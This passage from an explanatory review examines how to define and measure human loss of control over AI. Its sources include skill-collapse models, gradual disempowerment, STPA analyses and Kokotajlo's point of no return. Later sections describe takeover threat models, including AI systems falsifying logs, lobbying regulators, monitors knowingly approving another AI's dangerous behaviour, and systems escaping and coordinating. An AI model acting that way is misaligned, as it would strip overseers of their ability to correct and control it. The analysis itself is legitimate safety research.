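In the first equation, people learn at a rate α when they have some skill to build on, still have something to learn and do some of the work themselves. They forget at a rate β as they delegate. The constant ε, which is set at 0.01 and unrelated to the cut-off above, lets them relearn slowly even after losing all their skill. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI outperforms people (at a rate γ) and when other people are delegating (at a rate δ). D̄ is average delegation, which equals D if everybody behaves alike.

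While K is below 1, society can settle in either of two stable states. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). An unstable balance point, called a saddle, lies between these states. The system reaches it only along one line, which separates the societies that end up skilled from those that end up dependent. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, and γ and δ both 0.5) and K at 0.85, the saddle lies at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. A society with 94% of full skill becomes completely dependent if it delegates slightly more than 9% of its work, but returns to full skill if it delegates slightly less. As K rises, the saddle moves towards the skilled state. The two merge at K = 1, leaving dependence as the only stable outcome.

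The paper's best-known result is a threshold near K = 0.85, above which skill collapses. Park and colleagues found it by simulating 100 people over 200 steps, running the simulation 50 times for each value of K and averaging skill over the last 20 steps. In the equations alone, the skilled state survives until K reaches 1, but the simulation includes random variation that can push people across the dividing line earlier.

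| AI capability K | Average human skill H at the end |
|---|---|
| Just below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

At the steepest point, raising K by 0.01 lowers skill by about 0.12. Park and colleagues call this an enrichment paradox, after an ecological result in which more food for the prey destabilises predator and prey. Changing the other settings moved the threshold within a range of about 0.82 to 0.92.

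These figures are hard to derive from the published equations. The simulated people start with skill (H) near 0.8 and delegation (D) near 0.1. With those values and K at 0.79, the equations put delegation past the saddle's level within six steps, while skill is still about 0.83, and the society then collapses. In the reported simulation, skill stays above 0.80 at that K. The simulation also uses a "scope" setting of 0.7, for the share of tasks AI can do, which appears in neither equation and may explain the difference. Until somebody settles this, the evidence that a collapse occurs is stronger than the evidence for where it occurs.

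### How well the data support it

Park and colleagues first fitted the forgetting rate β to studies of four skills.

| Skill | Measured decline | Period | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Detecting growths in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Situational awareness of airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

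Each skill has one data point and one adjustable number to match it, so the fit would have been perfect for any decline. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no degrees of freedom. Two of the declines are also measured indirectly. The aviation figure is the share of pilots who failed a task, and the navigation figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and memory. Park and colleagues say the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares rates per session with rates per month. Per month, the colonoscopy rate is about 43 times the aviation rate.

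The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Two simpler alternatives explain more: exponential decay explains 96.1%, and a separate straight line for each country explains 98.1%. Park and colleagues still prefer their model because it has only three parameters. They compare the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and their model scores 521, against 547 for exponential decay and 541 for the straight lines.

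This comparison seems to leave out the 15 starting levels that the model needs, one for each country, although the exponential model's 16 parameters include such levels. Counting these 15 extra parameters would raise the model's BIC by 15 × ln(102), or about 69, to 590, and put it last.

The PISA school data could not confirm a threshold. Park and colleagues treated each country's internet use as its level of delegation and fitted only the first equation. Internet use is a loose substitute for delegation, since a pupil with a smartphone may still do the homework unaided. More seriously, the first equation has only one stable level of skill for any fixed level of delegation. The two competing outcomes appear only when delegation also responds to skill. The second equation describes that response, and the PISA data did not test it.

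Park and colleagues also estimate K for real AI models by averaging their scores on four tests, relative to human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, so by this measure AI had already passed the threshold. A lower estimate of its bar exam performance reduces this score to 0.83. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If a sudden collapse of human skill were to follow within two or three years, some sign of it should now be visible. But the paper does not specify how long a simulation step lasts, so the model does not predict a date by which the collapse must happen. The model also treats K as constant, although AI improved throughout the period. Passing the threshold without a visible collapse therefore does not refute the model, which is a weakness in a theory meant to guide policy.

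Elsewhere, they describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, and say that current evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not the two stable states. They say that a gradual decline in skill as AI improves, or a full recovery once people stop using AI, would count against the hypothesis.

### How long relearning takes

Park and colleagues argue that dependence is practically irreversible because relearning from nothing takes about 1/(αε) steps, where α is a rate per step and ε has no unit. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 2,000 steps. If a step were a month, relearning would take about 167 years, and Park and colleagues do refer to centuries.

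However, 1/(αε) assumes that people go on learning at the rate at which they began. In the model learning speeds up, because each bit of skill helps people acquire more. Setting D to 0 in the first equation and solving it gives the time to go from no skill to H = 0.5:

t = ln[(0.51 / 0.01) × (1 / 0.5)] / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 steps

That is under eight years if a step is a month, and under two if it is a week. Recovery from H = 0.01 takes about 78 steps, which agrees with the 77.8 the paper gives in a separate discussion of ε. If people delegate everything, H falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in about 130 steps. So in this model, people regain the skill faster than they lost it if they stop using the AI.

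The obstacle to recovery is that people in the model never choose to stop using AI, because the equations make them delegate whenever AI does better. For the recovery to last at K = 0.85, they would have to go without AI for about 126 steps, until their own skill exceeded the AI's. If a government could enforce a ban for that long, the dependent state would be reversible under the recovery-probability definition for any T longer than the ban, but if nobody could enforce it, the same state would be irreversible. At K = 1 or above, no ban would produce a lasting recovery, because delegation would grow again as soon as people could choose.

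### Mandatory practice

A permanent rule that people do some tasks without AI is less drastic than a ban. In simulations at K = 0.90, requiring unaided work on 20% of tasks raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.305 is still well below 0.5, their threshold for resilience. Requiring 30% gave 0.418, and only the 40% rule exceeded the threshold, at 0.528. AI failures also help, because they too make people work unaided. Final skill was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

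One objection is that people who delegate a task can spend the time they save on something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill. Total human skill rose slightly when people spent all the freed time on the second skill, but only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. Once AI was good at both, both human skills collapsed.

### Individual learners

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) built a similar model of an individual learner. They too found a skilled outcome and a dependent one with a saddle between them, and proved that a single continuous curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. Two learners who start with almost the same skill and habits can therefore end up one skilled and the other dependent. Better AI shifts the curve so that more starting points lead to dependence. With their default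 settings, the saddle is at 33% delegation for an AI of skill 0.5 and, by their formula, at 11% for an AI of skill 0.8.

They proved that for every starting combination of skill and delegation, some level of AI skill puts the learner exactly on the dividing curve. A beginner can become dependent on an AI that would leave an expert unaffected, so the result does not support a universal threshold such as 0.85. A society would then have a range of thresholds, and its average skill might decline gradually.

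Huang and Vishnoi also explain how to test the model. Researchers would record what share of tasks each learner delegates, randomly assign occasional tasks that the learner must do alone, and score the AI on the same tasks. They could then estimate how fast learners forget and how fast their reliance grows, and draw the dividing curve. The model predicts that learners who start on opposite sides of the curve will diverge and that those who start on the same side will converge. If they do not, the model is wrong. Nobody has run this test, but a school or a software company could do so with records it may already keep.

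### The state space nobody has measured

A definition in terms of recovery probability meets the first two of the four requirements, since it names a quantity and a threshold. Two observers who share a model of the system will also agree on whether a loss of control is irreversible, and can do so before it happens. A critic has to say which equation, starting point or available action is wrong, which is more useful than arguing over the word "irreversible". But no one has a model of the real system of people and AI that is trustworthy enough to use this way.

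Such a model would need far more than two variables. It might include where copies of an AI system are running, who can cut their power, which services would fail without them, and whether the officials in charge would give the order. Standard reachability calculations divide each variable's range into a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, five variables give 10 billion states and ten give 10^20. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger systems, but someone must first specify how the system behaves.

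Researchers have begun to measure parts of this property. *GenCtrl* (2026) treats a conversation with an AI model as a control problem, with the user's prompts as the controls, and estimates from samples which outputs the user can obtain. It found that current language and image models were seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks. However, a model that does not reliably produce the output a user wants may still be easy to switch off.

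The hardest probabilities to estimate are those of recovering from the worst states. Engineers usually estimate such probabilities by running trials and counting the results. Moldovan and Abbeel's helicopter can be tested near the ground, where switching it off does no harm, but it cannot learn by experiment how to recover from a crash. People can likewise rehearse shutting down AI systems they still control. To estimate their chances of regaining control of one that has escaped, they have to extrapolate from those rehearsals, and the system may behave differently once it has more ways to resist.

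## The view that control means people's ability to set goals and achieve them

A recovery probability is the chance that people regain control, so it is only as clear as the idea of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that even researchers who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is or what exactly people would lose. They make this criticism of Stix and colleagues, among others.

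Most definitions concern control over AI, but Chin and colleagues think that people care more about what they themselves can do. People who could switch off every AI system might still be unable to run their hospitals. People might also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling AI.

Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or any one of several such states. The definition excludes travelling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable, and winning the lottery, which a player might do but not reliably. It also excludes making the sun rise tomorrow, which will happen whatever anyone does. The goal-setter may be one person, a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians.

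### Four conditions, and a city's food supply

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics and management theory to argue that control depends on four conditions. A city council, for example, might want every resident to be able to buy affordable fresh food. It would rely on shops, warehouses, lorries and AI software that places orders. The council could lose control of the food supply in four ways, even if no AI system were trying to run the city.

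The council must be able to set goals, and to replace them when circumstances change. Suppose it has spent its budget on software that minimises cost. After a flood it decides to keep two weeks' food in reserve, but the software cannot do this and the city cannot afford a replacement. The council has to keep using software that minimises cost, even though that is no longer its goal.

It also needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like the feedback Wiener described. If the software counts a delivery whenever a driver scans a label, and drivers scan crates they never unload, the council will believe the shelves are full and decide to do nothing, which would be the right decision if the information were true.

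The third condition is requisite variety, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby for having enough responses to meet whatever disturbances arise. If the city has dismissed the buyers who knew the local farmers, it has fewer options when a port closes. AI can also multiply the disturbances. The remaining staff could easily reject one fake order, but software can produce thousands at almost no cost, which would overwhelm them. Only the variety that people actually use counts, so food in an emergency warehouse is no help if a rule forbids anyone to open it.

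Finally, the parts of the system must not work against the goal of the whole. If every supermarket's software orders extra stock when it predicts a shortage, the supermarkets together may empty the warehouses and cause the shortage. Chin and colleagues cite a case from 2011, in which two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and pushed the price of one book above $23 million, so neither seller could sell it.

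These conditions overlap. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One investigator could say that the seal lacked the variety to cope with cold, and another could say that NASA's goal of launching often conflicted with its goal of launching safely. Both would agree that NASA lost control but would recommend different remedies.

### Who loses control, and of what

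On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether control was lost without saying who lost it and which goal it concerned. When a delivery driver steals a lorry full of parcels, the company loses control of its deliveries, but the driver achieves their own goal.

The *Titanic* shows why the level of the goal matters. Chin and colleagues note that if the iceberg had ruptured four watertight compartments instead of five, the crew would have lost those compartments but probably reached New York. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the crew would have lost the ship, but the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late. Some survivors did lose their belongings and arrive late, but they achieved the more important goal of reaching America alive.

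This view also implies that AI already causes partial losses of control. In trials that Chin and colleagues describe, people who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of test problems after researchers withdrew it, compared with 73% for people who never had one. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could reverse its decision because there were still people with the right skills who wanted the jobs.

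### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a similar loss could spread through a whole society. People influence institutions through votes, strikes and boycotts, but also by being needed to run them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every institution so far has needed people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People earn money by producing things and spend it on what they want, so production largely follows their wants. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may be able to do those too. Competition would then push firms to replace people, and people would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, making them even easier to replace. As income moved away from workers, production would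 follow their wants less closely.

Culture matters because it shapes which goals people set. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, and an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can invent ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about it became training data for later models, and models from other companies can easily reproduce the same behaviour.

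Some governments already get more revenue from oil than from taxes, and can more easily ignore their citizens. But even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order or allow a coup. Automated police and soldiers would remove that check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy government tries to repair a damaged economy, it often just moves the problem. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them.

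People could lose control and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Bales (2024) draws finer distinctions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that AI undermines people's capacity to build good lives, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales devised these terms for an AI takeover, but they also fit gradual disempowerment. For example, a population living well on state payments could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales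 concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

An AI system that could overrule people at any time would dominate them, even if it never used that power. People would still set and achieve their goals, so they would appear to be in control under the goal-based definition. To avoid this conclusion, "reliably" in that definition has to mean that people could still achieve their goals if the AI system stopped cooperating.

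The definition also partly supports critics of gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI that shares people's aims could increase their effective control, because people are often selfish or incompetent. If control means achieving goals, this could well be true. For example, a city that hands its food supply to a better planner may feed its residents more reliably. To stay in control, the city council would still need to be able to change the planner's instructions or take the job back.

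### Failure of a whole control structure

Safety engineers can look for weaknesses of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within its safety limits, which can happen even when every part works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI.

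Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. For each order, they ask what would happen if somebody failed to give it when it was needed, gave it when it wasn't, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it in force too long or not long enough. An order to stop the city's purchasing software, for example, might come only after the warehouses were empty, or might lapse before engineers had fixed the fault. Finally, analysts look for what might cause each of these failures.

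Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They define loss of control there as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is easier to test than a general ability to achieve goals, because it specifies four actions and a deadline. If monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a change that causes serious harm within ten, the company has lost control by this definition, even if its off switch works.

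Carlucci and colleagues based the imaginary company on real developers' published safety policies and on current law. These documents assign nobody to several important tasks, including pausing or restricting AI systems and reporting incidents. They name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can cut one back. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned these tasks privately. An inspector could still look for such gaps before any harm occurred, which meets the requirement that a test work in advance. Getting observers to agree is harder. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

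It is also unclear how far STPA extends to more capable AI. Barrett and colleagues set aside whether an AI system has the right goals, and they leave open whether their framework would work for AGI or superintelligence. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on Leveson's ideas by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies the main difficulty, which is that AI systems can act on the people and institutions meant to oversee them. They might falsify the logs that a company relies on or help to lobby a regulator, and when they replace researchers they also replace potential whistleblowers. Each breach makes the next one easier, so the essay treats loss of control as a process that may take many steps to reach a point of no return. An analyst who follows this approach would check at every level, from the company to the legislature, whether the overseers can still sense,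 understand, decide and act.

### Missed trains and lost elections

One could object that the goal-based definition makes loss of control too common. Chin and colleagues accept that it is common, and give examples such as people missing trains, companies damaging goods and governments losing elections.

They rank goals to avoid treating these as equivalent to a catastrophe. Operational goals, such as catching a particular train, serve tactical and strategic goals, which serve a person's or society's ideals. A traveller who misses one train and takes the next has lost control only of an operational goal. A failure is dangerous if it spreads to higher-level goals or if people cannot recover from it.

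This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't give an official a threshold. Chin and colleagues do not say how high a goal must be before losing it is an emergency, and they acknowledge that a goal's level depends on whose perspective is taken. Hiring a driver is routine for a delivery company, while getting the job may be a major life decision for the driver. They also deliberately let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal.

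A more serious problem is that, on this view, people could regain control by wanting less. Suppose the city's residents gradually stop caring what they eat and want only whatever the software sends. They now set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when people adopt goals that undermine their higher ones, but the higher goals may change too. Chin and colleagues themselves warn that recommendation algorithms could shift the goals of humanity as a whole. One remedy is to judge control by the goals people held at some earlier date, but this brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

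### What one would measure

A simple measure of control over a goal g is

C(g) = P(g happens if people aim for it) − P(g happens if they do not)

C gives the right answer in the cases that the definition excludes. The sun rises either way, so C is 1 − 1 = 0. C is also 0 for faster-than-light travel, which happens in neither case, and very nearly 0 for winning the lottery. If schools receive fresh fruit in 95% of the weeks when the council asks for it and in 15% of the weeks when it does not, C is 0.80. If the AI software sends fruit in 95% of weeks whatever the council asks for, C is 0, even though the schools receive fruit at least as often as before.

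A council could measure this by changing its requests in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether deliveries changed to match. Nobody could run such an experiment on humanity's goals, but researchers could track many smaller decisions by voters, shareholders and ministers, and check whether outcomes matched them less closely as institutions used more AI. Without random assignment, they would struggle to separate the effect of a decision from the effect of whatever led people to make it.

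Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that are easier to collect, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Two statisticians could agree on most of these figures. But they mainly measure how much AI does, and people could delegate a great deal while still getting what they asked for. A rising AI share would be more worrying if C were falling at the same time.

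### Whether any loss is irreversible

The goal-based view allows for irreversible losses, but most of them matter only to the people involved. For example, someone who misses the only train to a funeral can never attend it. For humanity, the relevant goals are those people would continue to have, such as being able to remove a government. Chin and colleagues say that in extreme cases humanity's loss of control may be irreversible, because it would rule out futures in which people could realise their highest ideals, but they give no test for when this has happened. They distinguish failures that die down from failures that grow, but growth alone does not make a loss permanent, because people may still stop a growing failure later.

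The definition based on recovery probability can supply the missing test if it specifies the people and the goal. For example, one could claim that a country's citizens have less than a 5% chance of regaining the power to remove their government within 20 years. The loss of control might be irreversible for the citizens even if a small group that had used AI to seize power remained fully in control. Testing such a claim would still require a trustworthy model of the society.

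The best reason to expect a low probability of recovery is the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People usually recover lost influence by using the influence they have left. A strike works only if employers need the strikers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if soldiers might refuse to fire. Even brutal systems in the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI removes these sources of influence one after another, people will have less influence to use in each later attempt at recovery.

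*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people could not respond to such problems as they appear. Early on they probably could, since they would still have votes, wages and skills to bargain with. The mechanism is a reason to think that recovery becomes less likely over time, but we cannot infer from it how fast this happens or whether the chance ever gets close to zero. In the model of skill loss by Park and colleagues, for instance, people relearn fairly quickly once they stop using AI. Researchers could use cases like Klarna's to check whether organisations that try to reverse automation fail more often, or pay more, the longer they have relied on it.

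## The view that control is lost at an early point of no return, before any takeover

If people's chances of regaining influence shrink over time, those chances may become negligible well before any AI system holds power. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) argued that people should plan around this earlier moment. He called it the point of no return and defined it as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly.

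Kokotajlo was thinking partly of career advice. Someone who expects a takeover in 15 years might spend the first ten gaining qualifications. That plan fails if nobody can change the outcome after year eight, even if no AI system has taken over by then.

He gave three examples. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align its goals with people's. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to talk them out of it. The AI systems might then take years to conquer the world, but people could no longer prevent it. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than safety research does. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise, and persuasion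 tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously.

Only the first example requires an AI that could overpower people. In the third, every AI system might obey its users. But the second and third are less certain to be irreversible than the first, because they depend on public opinion and political will, which can change quickly after a disaster.

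Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with much the same idea. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord dated an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. For an asteroid impact, that moment might be the last day on which people could launch a mission to deflect the asteroid or start storing enough food. Ord said the deflection methods under discussion would not work on asteroids 10 kilometres across. For an asteroid that large, the last useful date might depend on food stores alone.

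### Before the economy speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could come years before AI made the world economy grow much faster, which was how many forecasters expected the arrival of powerful AI to show up. To speed up the whole economy, AI may have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies need time to design products and build factories. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. An AI system whose safety training had failed might only need to convince officials that the training had worked.

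Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Anyone waiting for faster growth as a sign of European dominance would have recognized it about 150 years late.

Kokotajlo says these arguments are not conclusive, and that the point of no return might instead come when growth speeds up, or years later. The precedent also gives only a vague date, between about 1000 and 1700. Most of the conquered territories eventually became independent, so European rule was reversible, although the deaths and the destruction of whole societies were not.

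### Putting a number on influence

Kokotajlo did not say how much ability to reduce the risk counts as significant. One way to make this exact is to define influence at time t as

I(t) = P(good outcome if people act as well as they can from t) − P(good outcome if they do nothing from t)

The point of no return is then the date when I falls below a chosen threshold.

Ord estimated something close to this measure, though for all existential risks this century, not only AI. He put the chance of catastrophe at about one in three if people carry on mostly ignoring the risks, and thought a serious effort could remove nearly all of it. Humanity's influence, the difference between those two levels of risk, is therefore about a third. Ord suggested that this difference might be a better headline figure than his best guess of the actual risk, one in six. He also warned that "business as usual" is hard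 to define, and that carrying on as now is not the same as doing nothing.

The following example uses invented numbers.

| Time | Best achievable chance of a good outcome | Chance if people do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Two years later | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Four years later | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If influence falls steadily between these dates, it drops below 0.25 after 16 months and below 0.10 after 39 months. Two observers who agree on every probability could therefore date the loss of control nearly two years apart because they chose different thresholds.

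Influence also falls when things go well. Suppose researchers solve the safety problem, so that the chance of a good outcome is 0.99 if people do their best and 0.97 if they do nothing. Influence is then 0.02, lower than any value in the table. A definition of lost control therefore needs a second condition, for example that the best achievable chance of a good outcome is below 0.5. It also has to specify the cause. Kokotajlo later added that people should distinguish points of no return caused by AI from those caused by other events, such as nuclear war or a pandemic.

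Influence can rise while the situation gets worse. If the best achievable chance stays at 0.75 but the chance with no action falls from 0.40 to 0.20, influence, the difference between them, rises from 0.35 to 0.55 because more depends on what people do. Influence is therefore useful for deciding where to put effort, but it is a poor measure of danger. The best achievable chance, which is close to a recovery probability, is a better guide to how much people could still save.

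### Who "we" are, and compared with when

Kokotajlo uses "we" to mean people trying to reduce the risk from AI, whom he elsewhere describes as a tiny group of "researchers and weirdos". In his first example, these people cannot stop other developers, but a government that could close the developers' data centres still might. The point of no return could then come earlier for the researchers than for the government.

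Judging whether humanity has lost control should presumably involve considering everyone's options. But if those options include everything that people could physically do, the point of no return may never come. One commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* pointed out that somebody "could" always sit down and type the source code of a friendly AI. The definition therefore has to exclude actions that nobody knows how to take, and perhaps those that would need impossibly good coordination.

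Kokotajlo said in the same discussion that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return is when what remains "mostly dries up". If that means losing four-fifths of it, the threshold is 0.07 at the start of the example, when influence is 0.35. An observer two years later, when influence is 0.20, would set the threshold at 0.04. An observer after four years, when influence is 0.04, would set it at 0.008, and would therefore place the point of no return still in the future.

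On this reading, people who still have any influence can never correctly say that they have passed the point of no return. This reading suits someone choosing a career, because they can affect only the future. But a government that wants to know whether control has already been lost would have to compare people's current influence with their influence in a fixed year.

### Whether there is a single date

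Another commenter objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions, and gave the example of catching a falling ball in a net. If a net can stop a 1-kilogram ball that has been falling for two seconds, a net that can absorb twice the momentum can stop it after four. Nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net. Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative to a particular person or group. The last moment for catching the ball is still a physical fact once we know which net is available.

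The commenter's deeper objection was that people lose influence continuously. In the commenter's view, they lost some when OpenAI was founded, some when Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on making AI safe, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A takeover would be a physical event with a definite date, but the commenter thought it would be surprising if anyone could identify a single event as the point when it all went wrong.

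Kokotajlo partly answered this objection in the post, writing that influence might disappear over several years and that the loss might already have begun. The commenter considered this an afterthought, since the post's title and most of its argument still describe the point of no return as a date.

The faster influence falls, the less the choice of threshold matters. If influence dropped from 0.35 to 0.04 in one month, every threshold between those figures would give a date within that month, and a single date would be a good approximation. This might happen in Kokotajlo's first example, if a rival released a dangerous system. In his second, where AI gradually spreads through the economy, the choice of threshold could move the date by a decade. Publishing estimates of influence for several years would be more informative than naming one of those years as the point of no return.

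### States of vulnerability

One could ask whether AI systems are already in a position to take control, instead of estimating how much people could still change. Stix and colleagues call this position a state of vulnerability. Society enters it when a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. People might create this state by using AI in critical infrastructure or the military because their competitors do. An AI system might also create it, for instance by exploiting security flaws to get resources nobody meant it to have.

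The trigger would be a malfunction, such as misalignment or an ordinary fault. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out such faults in advance, even if researchers solve misalignment. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, and that every deployment risks this unless the chance of a trigger is zero.

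This view is too pessimistic as a general rule. With a constant 2% chance of a trigger each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 64%. But if better safeguards halved the annual chance every year, the chance of a trigger ever occurring would stay below about 4%. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend several layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning to keep the loss "suspended" indefinitely.

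A society can be vulnerable in this sense without having passed the point of no return, since officials may still be able to withdraw an AI system's permissions. In Kokotajlo's third example, a society has passed that point without being vulnerable, because people have lost the ability to change course but no AI system can yet take control.

Auditors could partly observe a state of vulnerability by recording what each AI system can access and what its operators allow it to do. It is much harder to find out what a system could obtain by itself. Stix and colleagues do not know when society will cross the threshold, and they warn that people may be unable to tell whether a loss of control is suspended, or what is holding it back.

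### Carlsmith's global vulnerability

Joe Carlsmith's essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* describes similar "global vulnerability conditions", in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seize it, because people actively restrict what the systems can do, or through some combination of the two. In the worst case, AI systems could already take over easily, and people are relying on them not to want to.

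People could lose control to several AI systems, even if no single one is dominant. A system meant to monitor another might knowingly approve its dangerous behaviour. Or one company's AI might turn against people, and another company's AI might independently do the same when they ask it for help. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over alone. But they would probably do it by using other powerful AI systems as a check, which would leave them vulnerable to the whole group. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts a takeover by several systems has more to explain, including why all the systems would be misaligned and, if they cooperated, why they would choose to.

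Applying Carlsmith's definition means asking what AI systems could do if nobody tried to restrict them. He suggests imagining a very incautious developer, though he admits that this default is somewhat unclear. Testers could partly answer the question by removing the safeguards from an isolated copy of a company's network and recording how often an AI system breaks out. They could not observe whether a real escape would permanently disempower humanity, so they would still have to forecast whether the "global" part of the definition is met.

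### AI that no longer needs people

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a more physical milestone, self-sufficient AI, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips, and build and repair the robots that did this work. The robots and factories must already exist, or the systems must be able to build them before the power fails, so being capable of these tasks in principle is not enough.

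Self-sufficiency matters for extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But they might take over earlier and manipulate or force people to keep the machines running. AI systems could also become self-sufficient while people were still more powerful. In a later post, Cotra describes a world where every country relies on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over. She places that world well past the point at which AI is barely self-sufficient. Reaching self-sufficiency therefore does not show whether people have lost control.

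Forecasts of when AI will no longer need humans differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years. As an example of slow adoption, Lee cited a company whose delivery robots had worked well six years earlier but were still not everywhere. He also doubted that AI systems could quickly learn the unwritten skills of chip workers. If those workers disappeared, he argued, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra expected AI companies to train their systems on such skills, because the shortage of chips makes automation profitable.

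They largely agreed, however, on what to watch. Both would track how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Lee would pay particular attention to the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would focus on the quality of their hands and on how much of chip production and power generation is already automated.

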